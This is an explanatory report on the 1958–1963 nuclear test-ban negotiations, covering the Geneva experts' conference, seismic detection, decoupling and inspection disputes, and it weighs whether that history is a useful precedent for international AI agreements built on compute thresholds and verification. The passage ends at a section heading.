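# Disanalogies between the nuclear test-ban path to a treaty and AI agreement-making

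## What is the test-ban path, and why is it cited for AI?

The test-ban path is the sequence of events that led from a meeting of scientists in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to the first treaty limiting nuclear weapon tests, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. States test nuclear weapons by exploding them to find out whether they work and how powerful they are. All three countries had tested hydrogen bombs by the end of 1957. Many of these tests were in the open air, where the explosions threw up radioactive dust that winds carried a long way before it settled. This fallout made testing a public issue as well as a military one.

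Some researchers and campaigners who want an international agreement on artificial intelligence cite these years as a precedent. Two rival blocs with very little trust in each other agreed to a common rule, and scientists from both sides met to discuss the technical questions before the diplomats did.

### The sequence in dates

- March 1954: An American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific drops fallout on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests against testing begin in Japan and spread to other countries.
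- July 1957: Scientists from East and West hold the first Pugwash conference, named after the village in Nova Scotia where they meet. They are answering a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell on the danger of nuclear weapons.
- 1 July to 21 August 1958: Government-appointed scientists from both blocs hold the Conference of Experts in Geneva on how to detect violations of a test ban. They recommend a worldwide network of staffed monitoring stations, or control posts.
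- Autumn 1958: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain open talks on a treaty against all tests on 31 October. Within days all three have stopped testing, though no treaty obliges them to. This is the testing moratorium.
- September 1961: The Soviet Union resumes testing, and the United States follows two weeks later.
- 1962: The talks on a full ban stall. In October the Cuban Missile Crisis brings the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.
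- 5 August 1963: The three governments sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and it enters into force on 10 October.

The talks that opened in 1958 aimed to ban every kind of nuclear test, but the treaty of 1963 left underground explosions legal. In the years between, Time reported from Geneva, the Americans insisted on international inspection and the Russians called it another form of espionage. A ban on all tests came only with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force. Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, date the appearance of all the 1996 treaty's most important technical problems to the years between 1958 and 1963.

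### Some terms

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement follow its rules. A state can do part of this without being let into the other side's territory, by photographing it from satellites or by recording ground shaking with seismometers outside its borders. Diplomats call such remote monitoring national technical means, a phrase from the US-Soviet arms treaties of 1972.

On-site inspection requires a country to let foreign or international inspectors visit a place where someone suspects a breach. A test ban needed this because a seismometer cannot always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1958, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* described the plan, in which a control team would search the area when the instruments left an event unidentified.

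In AI, the basic unit is the training run, the computation that produces a model from data. A model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Compute is the amount of computation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Because FLOP can be added up, a law or treaty can set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run falls under a rule. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that no single measure is perfect but recommends FLOP thresholds as a relatively straightforward way to decide which training runs to cover.

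Unofficial dialogue, also called Track II, means talks between experts from different countries who do not represent their governments. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* advises organisers of such talks on AI to encourage joint truth-seeking and avoid the atmosphere of a negotiation. Pugwash was an unofficial dialogue, but the Conference of Experts was official, since governments picked the delegates and waited for their report. Writers who credit "the scientists" with the 1963 treaty do not always make clear which of the two they mean. The US-China AI dialogue, which the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to establish, is also official.

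### Who draws the comparison

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are much older and broader than those that cite the test ban. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power plants. People who cite the test ban usually draw on its order of events, or only on the fact that rivals once agreed to stop doing something, rather than on an institution, as Guterres and Altman did.

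Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema* magazine, applies the test-ban sequence to AI, with scientists meeting first and a treaty following. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, he credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing several arms control agreements, and lists first the 1963 treaty, which he calls the Partial Test Ban Treaty. He then presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety as a similar exchange for the present. In these meetings, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, draft common positions on AI risk. Gardels was writing after the third meeting, in Venice in 2024, where participants called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together and for independent funds to develop verification methods. They also argued that countries in earlier periods of tension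 were able to bind themselves to particular treaties because they had verification methods everyone trusted, and that this could happen again. According to Hi-Network, which relayed a Financial Times report, scientists at an earlier meeting in Beijing that year wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had helped to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War and that humanity needed to coordinate again.

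Aaron Scher cites the US-Soviet limits on nuclear testing for a narrower purpose. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In his seminar talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) used the test limits, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to show that states have done things somewhat like a superintelligence treaty before. He warned the audience against concluding that such a treaty would be routine.

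A third use treats arms control as a list of measures. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026) recommends nuclear arms control as the template for governing AI, including red lines, declared thresholds, crisis channels and, where possible, verification, but doubts that it can provide enforcement.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched databases and the web for English-language works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly draw on the nuclear domain, and selected 43. The selection excluded pieces that discuss the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, and it does not show what share of all writing on AI governance uses the comparison. Hatz's impression is that nuclear models appear dominant, particularly in proposals about global catastrophe and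 international security.

Hatz sorts the 43 works by the problem they address:

- How a society first handles a transformative technology. These authors study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, for international control of atomic energy.
- Rivalry between great powers. Here authors adapt ideas such as deterrence, or compare control over advanced chips with control over uranium and plutonium.
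- International institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and verification the recurring difficulty.
- Safety regulation inside a country, with lessons from nuclear power plants, accident reporting and liability law.

The test ban belongs with the international agreements but is not prominent among them. Hatz's examples of arms control treaties that authors have studied for lessons on military AI are the treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. However, one of the 43 works, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), counts test bans as one of three clusters of nuclear arms control treaties that states have concluded since the early 1960s, each with its own monitoring system.

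Hatz also argues that most uses of the nuclear analogy remain valid despite the obvious differences between the two technologies. Authors borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, draw warnings from its failures, or find encouragement in the fact that statesmen once took very ambitious proposals seriously. None of this requires AI to be much like a bomb. Hatz holds that copying a policy from one field to the other does require a close likeness, and offering the years 1958 to 1963 as a path to follow comes close to copying a policy.

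### The argument in four premises

The argument for following the test-ban path with AI has four premises. Each is a claim about the nuclear case and needs a matching claim about AI.

1. The banned act was bounded. A nuclear explosion happens at a particular time and place, and there is seldom any question of whether an event counts as one. The three governments could describe what they were giving up in a treaty of five short articles. The usual candidate for AI is a training run above a compute threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty with training limits of this kind.

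2. A breach gave off a signal that others could pick up. An explosion in the air releases radioactive debris, and the debris crosses borders. AI has no debris, so its advocates point to the industry that training depends on. Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called that industrial process akin to the largely traceable one behind nuclear weapons, and noted how few countries control the supply chain. (He is comparing AI with the making of bombs, which is a different thing from testing them.)

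3. Experts settled the technical question first. Before the diplomats sat down in October 1958, scientists from both blocs had already reported on what a monitoring system could detect. Gardels's hope for the International Dialogues on AI Safety is of this sort: he thinks that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can correct the momentum that money and national rivalry have given to AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related point about arms control in general, where networks of experts supplied the knowledge behind the safeguards.

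4. Governments signed because of it. Once they knew that they could catch a cheat, on this account, the main obstacle to a treaty was gone. The AI version is that a sound and shared method of verification would lead governments to an agreement they now avoid.

A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. Someone might agree that a large training run is a definable act and that its electricity use makes it detectable, and still think that governments will sign nothing until they are frightened. The last premise is also harder to establish, because the experts' meeting in 1958 could have preceded the 1963 treaty without causing it. Gardels himself writes only that Pugwash "proved influential". If agreement on detection brought the governments to sign, then anyone deciding what to fund or organise now has reason to speed up research on verifying AI. If they signed for other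 reasons, that research may still be necessary, but it will not produce a treaty by itself.

Sceptics reply that AI has neither a clearly defined act to ban nor a comparable way of detecting a breach. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Gordon Goldstein, a writer on technology and international security, calls the history of arms control an inadequate model for the future. He relies on a sentence from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) by Anthropic, an AI company that would like a verified slowdown to be possible: "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Anthropic adds that the inputs to a training run are general purpose, and that whoever continues in secret while others pause could take the lead. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts AI with chemical weapons: the nerve agent sarin has no civilian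 use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. Goldstein also writes that Anthropic's discussion of how to manage the danger never mentions China, and that a global pause is unattainable without Beijing.

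## What did the 1958 Conference of Experts settle?

In seven weeks at Geneva, the Conference of Experts agreed on how to detect nuclear explosions in the air, at sea and underground, and on the size of a worldwide network of detection stations. The delegates did not agree on who could order an inspection when the network recorded an event that nobody could identify. Their figures for underground tests were based on measurements of a single explosion.

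### Two readings of one meeting

For years the United States had wanted a working system of controls before it signed any ban, while the Soviet Union, wary of espionage, wanted the ban first. Richards and Zavales describe a shift in 1957, when Soviet diplomats at disarmament talks in London unexpectedly accepted control posts on Soviet territory and took up a British suggestion that technical working groups study how to monitor a ban.

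On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a very large series of tests nine days earlier, and an American series was due to begin within weeks. President Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but on 8 April he proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, arguing that experts could not solve a political problem. Eisenhower wrote back on 28 April that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect", and Khrushchev accepted on 9 May.

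Soviet officials took that sentence to mean that a ban was coming and the experts would handle the formalities, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was possible.

The two governments picked their delegations accordingly. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team, which included Semyon Tsarapkin, a very senior Foreign Ministry diplomat. The American delegates were three physicists, James Fisk, Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence, advised by about a dozen physicists and seismologists. The State Department sent only three observers, all fairly junior. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters in June that he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, politics had still shaped the choice of scientists, with Lawrence opposed to a test ban,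 Bacher moderately in favour and Fisk considered neutral.

Britain, France and Canada joined the Americans in a single Western team. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent their own delegations, but Herbert Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that these only presented papers the Soviets had apparently prepared. Scoville worked for the CIA and wrote for official readers, so his account is well informed but comes from the American side.

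TIME's *Down to Business* reported that the Soviets threatened to boycott the conference just before it was due to start. The delegates then spent the first two or three days arguing about its purpose. The Soviets wanted the West to promise in advance that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. When the Western team refused, the Soviets asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and then accepted a technical agenda.

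### Explosions in the air, at sea and in space

The United States already detected Soviet tests routinely from outside Soviet territory. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) gave the National Security Council an Air Force description of the system. Stations around the Soviet Union monitored pressure waves, ground shaking and radio pulses, and aircraft flying from bases in Japan, Alaska and elsewhere carried filters to catch radioactive dust. By early 1958 the system had identified 48 Soviet tests. Five were detected only by the filters, and the aircraft found no debris from four others, so no single method would have detected them all.

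The experts at Geneva worked through the same methods and agreed on what each could do:

- Sound in the air. With enough listening posts, pressure waves would reveal and locate a 1-kiloton explosion up to an altitude of 30 kilometres, perhaps 50. Meteor falls and volcanic eruptions occasionally make similar waves.
- Radioactive debris. Ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would pick up fallout from a 1-kiloton explosion in the lowest 10 kilometres of the atmosphere, 5 to 20 days after the event. An aircraft sent to the right area could collect a fresher sample within two to five days and fix the time and place more closely.
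- Radio. Gamma rays from an explosion on or above the ground produce a radio pulse. Beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to tell from the pulse of a lightning flash.
- Sound under water. Instruments in the ocean can pick up even small explosions 10,000 kilometres away.

The delegates had only theory about detecting explosions at very high altitude, since neither side reported any experience of it. They discussed two methods, instruments to watch the upper atmosphere and satellites carrying radiation detectors, but recommended neither after arguing about the wording for most of a Saturday.

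The Soviet scientists tended to argue from theory that detection was easy, and the Western scientists answered with measurements showing that it was hard. For sound waves, the Soviets proposed long, calculated detection ranges. Three Western scientists worked overnight on records of more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that practical ranges were much shorter. After some discussion, the Soviets accepted the Western text almost unchanged.

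Aircraft were harder to agree on, because a plane that collects dust can also take photographs. The Soviets maintained for weeks that ground posts were sufficient. Scoville thought they were waiting for instructions from Moscow. They eventually agreed that aircraft could sample the air over a country, provided the planes belonged to that country, flew routes fixed in advance and carried foreign observers. In late July, Fisk reported to Washington in *Telegram Denuc 103 From Geneva* that Fedorov's instructions had clearly changed during the meeting, and that the Russians wanted a test ban soon and would make concessions to get one. So the experts' agreement came partly from Western data and partly from a political decision in Moscow, which weakens 1958 as an example of scientists settling a question before politicians took it up.

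### Underground: detecting is easier than identifying

A nuclear explosion deep enough underground sends no debris, pressure wave or radio pulse into the air. Only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce, reach the surface.

Seismologists distinguish detecting a seismic event from identifying it as an explosion or an earthquake. According to the Air Force paper that Lay enclosed, the existing American stations would detect nearly every underground explosion of 10 kilotons or more across most of the Soviet Union, but could not identify any of them as nuclear. About 140 Soviet earthquakes a year were at least that strong, and analysts could recognise only about half of them as earthquakes, leaving about 70 unidentified.

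The experts accepted one method of telling explosions from earthquakes, which they called first motion. It uses the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and so the first to reach a distant station. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the ground should rise first at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground should rise first at some stations and drop first at others.

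The test can identify an earthquake but cannot confirm an explosion. If a single station reliably records a downward first motion, the event was almost certainly an earthquake. If every station records an upward one, the event may have been an explosion, or an earthquake whose downward motions reached none of the stations. More stations make such a miss less likely. Suppose, as a simplification, that an earthquake is equally likely to send an upward or a downward first motion to each station, independently of the others. Then two stations would both record upward motion for one earthquake in four, and five stations would all do so for one in 32. The conference adopted a rule that at least five stations should receive a signal strong enough to show the direction of first motion, and it expected to identify 90% of earthquakes this way.

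The test was hard to apply to weak signals because wind, storms and traffic keep the ground moving slightly all the time, and this noise hides the first small movement. According to the Air Force paper, first motion would probably be of little use at long range below 5 kilotons. Applying the test to small explosions therefore required monitoring stations close to every place where one might occur.

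### How many control posts?

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air. He expected the world's existing earthquake stations to cover underground tests.

The Western team objected that for a 1-kiloton underground explosion, five of his 100 posts would never receive a clear first motion. The existing stations could not make up for this. By Western estimates, they could detect and identify 90% of events at 20 kilotons and above, half of those at 5 kilotons and above, and only 5% of those at 1 kiloton and above. Many of them also belonged to governments that might have something to hide. At most stations, a technician could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires to reverse the recorded direction of the ground's movement.

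Two young American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that under the five-station rule the network would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events of 1 kiloton or more. They presented this as a report, not a formal proposal, but Fedorov said at once that the Soviet Union would not accept such a system.

The delegates then changed the standard. The Western side suggested designing the network for 5-kiloton explosions instead of 1-kiloton ones, and William Penney, head of the British delegation, proposed such a plan. A larger explosion sends a clear signal further, so fewer posts are needed to keep five within range. The 5-kiloton network required 160 to 170 land posts by Western criteria, and the Soviet design for the same yield had 130. Shortly before the conference ended, the Soviets agreed to the Western number.

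Penney's plan called for 160 to 170 land posts, with 100 to 110 on continents, 20 on large islands and 40 on small ones. About ten ships would cover stretches of ocean without suitable islands, bringing the total to 170 to 180, the figure the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave when the text came out at the end of August. Posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, about 1,700 in quieter parts of the continents and 2,000 to 3,500 in quiet ocean areas. Each would have about 30 specialists, supporting staff and an array of about ten seismographs. Between 15 and 20 posts would be in the Soviet Union.

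The network would identify 90% of earthquakes at least as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. The rest would need inspection. Both sides agreed on the percentage, but the Soviets expected 20 such unidentified events a year and the Americans expected 100. If each figure is a tenth of the total, the Soviets were assuming about 200 earthquakes of that strength a year and the Americans about 1,000.

The network would detect 1-kiloton explosions but could distinguish only a small share of them from earthquakes. Barth reports that the conference estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. On that estimate, even the 650-station network, with its 90% success rate, would have left about 1,000 events a year unexplained.

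Scoville read the bargaining over yields as evidence of Soviet good faith. By his account, the Soviets had insisted on the 1-kiloton standard, and a government that meant to test in secret would have welcomed a coarser one. This inference is weaker than he suggests. The Soviets also claimed that about 100 posts would meet the standard, but by the Western calculation that many would have fallen far short, and a strict standard with too few posts to apply it would have suited a government that meant to cheat. Scoville's better evidence is that the Soviets finally accepted the larger number of posts.

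### One underground explosion

All these numbers depended on knowing how strongly an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground. In the summer of 1958 the experts had only one contained nuclear explosion to go by, RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Livermore, the weapons laboratory behind it, had turned to underground testing partly because of fallout, and its test director recalled waiting up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable.

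The record of this one test was in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, first announced that seismographs had detected RAINIER no further than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After an outcry from scientists, it changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, because a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan instrument recorded numerous other signals about as strong on the same day. Someone who already knew the time of the test could find its signal in the recording, but someone looking for a secret test would have had little reason to pick it out.

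At Geneva the Soviets wanted to fill the gap with theory and data from TNT explosions, while the Americans replied that the RAINIER data were not consistent enough to extrapolate from. After seeing those data, the Soviets came to accept that identification was difficult. But nobody knew how well RAINIER represented other tests. The report that the National Security Council received that spring warned that a bomb of the same power might shake the ground much less if compressible material surrounded it. According to the report, only more nuclear explosions could resolve the uncertainty. It even suggested that the international authority enforcing a test ban begin by setting off some of its own.

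The experts nevertheless designed a network to a standard of 90% at 5 kilotons. Agreement on those figures broke down within months, when new American underground tests produced data that Fisk, in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, called considerably more reliable than RAINIER's.

### The Bethe panel and Teller's objection

A panel under Hans Bethe, a physicist on the president's Science Advisory Committee, produced the spring report. The panel's members came from that committee, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and included Scoville and Harold Brown. Richards and Zavales write that the panel proposed 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams. The declassified report, which is the better authority, gives about 70 in the Soviet Union and China together.

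The panel wanted several times as many posts as the Soviet Union accepted at Geneva, partly because it had a stricter aim of 1 kiloton and partly because it counted posts differently. It wanted 43 seismic stations, 30 acoustic and 30 radio, and held that seismic and acoustic instruments generally needed different sites. At Geneva the Soviets strongly favoured putting every instrument at every post, and the West agreed despite its doubts.

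The panel estimated that even with these stations, about 300 events a year of 1 kiloton or more in the two countries would remain unidentified, including 35 of 5 kilotons or more. Building the system would take about two years after an agreement and cost about $100 million, and running it would cost $30 million a year. Inspectors would need the right of immediate access to any suspected site.

Edward Teller, the physicist who was the most prominent American advocate of continued testing, said the panel had completely ignored deliberate evasion, and he and other critics faulted the conference for the same omission. He wrote that in the contest between the bootlegger and the police, the bootlegger has a great advantage. The 90% figure described how well the network would recognise natural earthquakes, which involve no attempt at concealment.

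Teller's charge was wrong about the panel. One appendix to its report, by Brown and Bethe, is titled *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, and another part of the report considers how the Soviets might hide a series of small tests. The public could not check this because the report was secret. Teller had a stronger case against the conference. Its delegates did consider faked seismic records and ways of shielding a bomb to suppress its radio pulse, but they assumed in their figures for underground tests that a tester would not try to weaken the seismic signal.

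Bethe's panel answered the bootlegger argument differently. It reasoned that a monitoring system does not have to catch every test if it makes the risk of exposure too high for a government to accept, and that this risk grows when a weapon needs several tests. For example, if each secret explosion had a one-in-five chance of exposure, there would be about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one in a series of five. The CIA member thought that far fewer stations would deter a significant programme. American intelligence also estimated that if the Soviets badly needed to test, they would probably denounce the agreement openly rather than risk being caught.

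Seismology cannot determine how much risk is enough to deter. Richards and Zavales criticise the panel for making political judgements without a diplomat or political scientist among its members. The panel claimed to have excluded all questions of policy, but calling its system "adequate for safeguarding" an agreement was a political judgement. The Conference of Experts made a similar judgement when its unanimous report called "a workable and effective control system" technically feasible, with the limitations it had listed. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed the treaty talks that opened that autumn.

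### Who could order an inspection?

The experts did agree on why inspections were necessary and what inspectors would do. The network could locate an event only to within a radius of about five miles, leaving nearly 80 square miles to search. Inspectors would look for recently used mine shafts and tunnels, excavations, and signs of the supplies and instruments that a test requires. If suspicion was strong and the location precise enough, they might drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample, the only proof of a violation. The CIA's contribution to the Bethe report added that inspectors had to arrive before the testers could remove their instruments.

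The speed of an inspection therefore mattered, and it depended on who could order one. The Western delegates wanted an inspection of every suspicious event that the network could not identify. The Soviets wanted the international control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member, so a government that had tested in secret could have blocked the inspection that would expose it. On the Bethe panel's figures, the Western rule might have sent inspectors to the Soviet Union and China about 35 times a year, to places that their governments had not chosen.

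Fisk's telegram had listed Soviet acceptance of "inspection" among the concessions of July, and Scoville thought it perhaps the most important concession of the conference. But the Soviets had accepted inspection only in principle. The conference ended without a rule for applying it, and the diplomats who took over in October were soon arguing over vetoes and then over how many inspections a year each side would allow. Scoville judged the network adequate to deter secret tests above 1 kiloton if a treaty protected the right to inspect, but unable to prevent deep underground tests "of even moderate yields" if it did not.

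## Why did the 1963 treaty leave out underground tests?

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many foreign inspections a ban on underground tests required, so in 1963 they signed a treaty that left those tests out and needed no inspections. The United States had offered a ban covering only tests in the air and the ocean as early as April 1959, but the Soviet Union refused any treaty that let underground testing continue. When Khrushchev dropped that condition in July 1963, the negotiators finished the text in ten days.

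### The moratorium and the first talks

On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks if the Soviet Union stopped too. Any extension would depend on progress towards a control system and other arms control measures.

The American government was divided over whether to halt testing. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) summarises declassified American records of a meeting on 13 August, while the Conference of Experts was still sitting. John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued against a halt because the negotiations would probably go on indefinitely. James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it was worth taking a chance, since the scientists at Geneva had discussed disarmament controls more seriously than anyone before them. Burr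 and Montford conclude that the experts' report was positive enough to make the American decision easier.

The talks opened on 31 October, after a last rush of tests by all three powers. The delegates argued for three weeks over an agenda, then went on without one. The Soviets soon presented a draft that banned every kind of test and relied on the experts' network to check compliance. The Western delegates objected that it included no control organisation or sanctions and ignored wider disarmament. By the December recess the Soviets had accepted a control commission in principle, and in January Eisenhower agreed to separate the ban from other disarmament measures. Both sides were still working from the experts' report.

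### New data from Nevada

In October 1958 the United States carried out Hardtack II, a Nevada test series that included several underground explosions. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the new recordings had undermined the Geneva figures. The recommended network would reach its 90% standard at about 20 kilotons instead of 5.

American seismologists had two reasons to think underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than expected. An explosion of a given yield now seemed to shake the ground less than the RAINIER test had suggested, so perhaps 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes matched it in strength. The direction of the first ground movement was also harder to read, because the movement had to be three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice as strong as the experts had assumed. Carl Romney, an Air Force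 seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

Romney's figures were badly wrong. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number for the Soviet Union and China was approximately zero. Romney had estimated that 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above occur worldwide each year, but the later figure was about 7,500. He had also underestimated what the network could detect. Burr and Montford add that Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that nobody found the error for several years because their work was so secret.

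Nobody at Geneva could know this in 1959. The Soviets replied that the experts' report was the only technical basis for the talks and refused to consider the new data. Dulles had expected them to see the new data as a breach of faith. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, he also thought there was not one chance in a hundred that they would accept adequate controls, and he preferred to let the talks fail over the Soviet veto on inspections so that Moscow would take the blame. McCone wanted to ban only atmospheric tests and keep testing underground.

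### The big hole

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then proposed hiding an underground test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity, a method seismologists call decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the explosion crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. Latter calculated that in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would stay low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, which would weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton bomb, twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, could then look like a 1-kiloton explosion.

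In theory, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could reduce its seismic signal 300-fold, but an American panel that reviewed the theory in March 1959 thought a tenfold reduction more likely. That July, Robert Bacher, a delegate to the 1958 talks, told senior officials that hiding a 10-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, equal to a sphere some 125 metres across. He doubted that this was practical but said the theory had survived severe scrutiny. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 confirmed the effect, though the reduction was less than 300-fold. Building a cavity proved difficult. In 1962 the Americans planned one for an explosion of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction.

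On 13 April 1959, Eisenhower proposed banning only the tests that could be policed, which were those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev refused. He objected that the Americans would go on testing underground and in space, and said that all tests could be policed. A month later, he gave ground on his demand for a veto over inspections. He suggested that the parties agree in advance on a number of inspections a year, so that the control commission would not need to vote on them. He wrote that the number need not be large, because the possibility of an inspection would deter cheating. Bethe's panel had reasoned similarly. From then on, the governments argued more about the number of inspections than about the principle.

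### The experts meet again

In November 1959 the Soviets agreed to discuss the seismic data, and many of the scientists who had met in Geneva in 1958 returned as Technical Working Group 2. Barth followed their arguments through the verbatim records. The Americans had instructions to update the 1958 estimates, but Fedorov set out to defend them and treated the experts' report as binding.

The Soviets first objected that the American seismograph did not exactly match the instrument specified in 1958. Fisk answered that no existing instrument did. The two sides then disagreed over which readings to count. Stations roughly 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres from an explosion receive weak signals, because a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves out. The Americans averaged all the readings, while the Soviets left out those from these stations. For BLANCA, the largest of the underground tests, the Americans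 calculated a magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1.

The two teams then fitted different formulas to the relation between magnitude (M) and yield in kilotons (Y):

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20-kiloton explosion, these give nearly the same magnitude, 4.95 and 5.07. For a 1-kiloton explosion, they give 3.65 and 4.2. This difference mattered a great deal because small earthquakes are very common. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets said 7,400 and later 3,000.

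Later measurements, which Richards and Zavales cite, put the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion in Nevada at about 3.9, between the two sides' estimates. At the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, it was about 4.45, higher than either side had claimed. The magnitude scales were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but the Soviet formula was closer for the Soviet Union, the country Washington most wanted to monitor. The Soviets had not yet tested underground and could not prove their formula. When they reported in 1960 that 660 tons of TNT in Central Asia had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada, Latter refused to believe them without more details.

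The Americans had the better case on the cavity theory. Latter opposed a test ban and Bethe supported one, yet they presented the theory together. A Soviet seismologist answered that a large cavity might even strengthen the signal. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. But Harold Brown, who attended as an adviser, wrote to McCone that December that the Soviets accepted the American claims about decoupling in private and denied them in the public sessions. Brown was a party to the dispute, so his letter is not decisive, but it suggests that at least some of the disagreement was for show.

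Every scientist in the group took his own country's side, and they reached no joint conclusion. The Soviet, British and American delegations each attached a separate statement to the report.

### A near-agreement and the end of the moratorium

The politicians made more progress in the next three months than the scientists had. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the other environments it thought it could monitor, but to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which it took to mean about 20 kilotons. This threshold set aside the small explosions, on which the experts had disagreed most. In March the Soviets accepted it on condition that nobody tested below it while the three countries did joint research on detection. Eisenhower agreed to a short moratorium on the smaller tests, against the advice of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

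The leaders still had to settle the length of the moratorium and the number of inspections, which they planned to do at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

The moratorium continued after the summit, though nobody had built a control post and Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing from the end of 1959. In April 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles told Kennedy that detecting a small secret Soviet test would be a matter of luck. On 28 August 1961 the Americans offered to give up the threshold in return for more control posts or inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, citing French tests and the crisis over Berlin. The size of the series showed that the Soviets had been preparing it for a long time. A new panel under Bethe concluded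 that they had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

Kennedy and Macmillan responded on 3 September with an offer to ban atmospheric tests, verified by each country's own monitoring. Khrushchev rejected it. In November he proposed almost the same ban plus a moratorium on underground tests, and the West refused. The Geneva conference broke up in January 1962.

### Three inspections or seven

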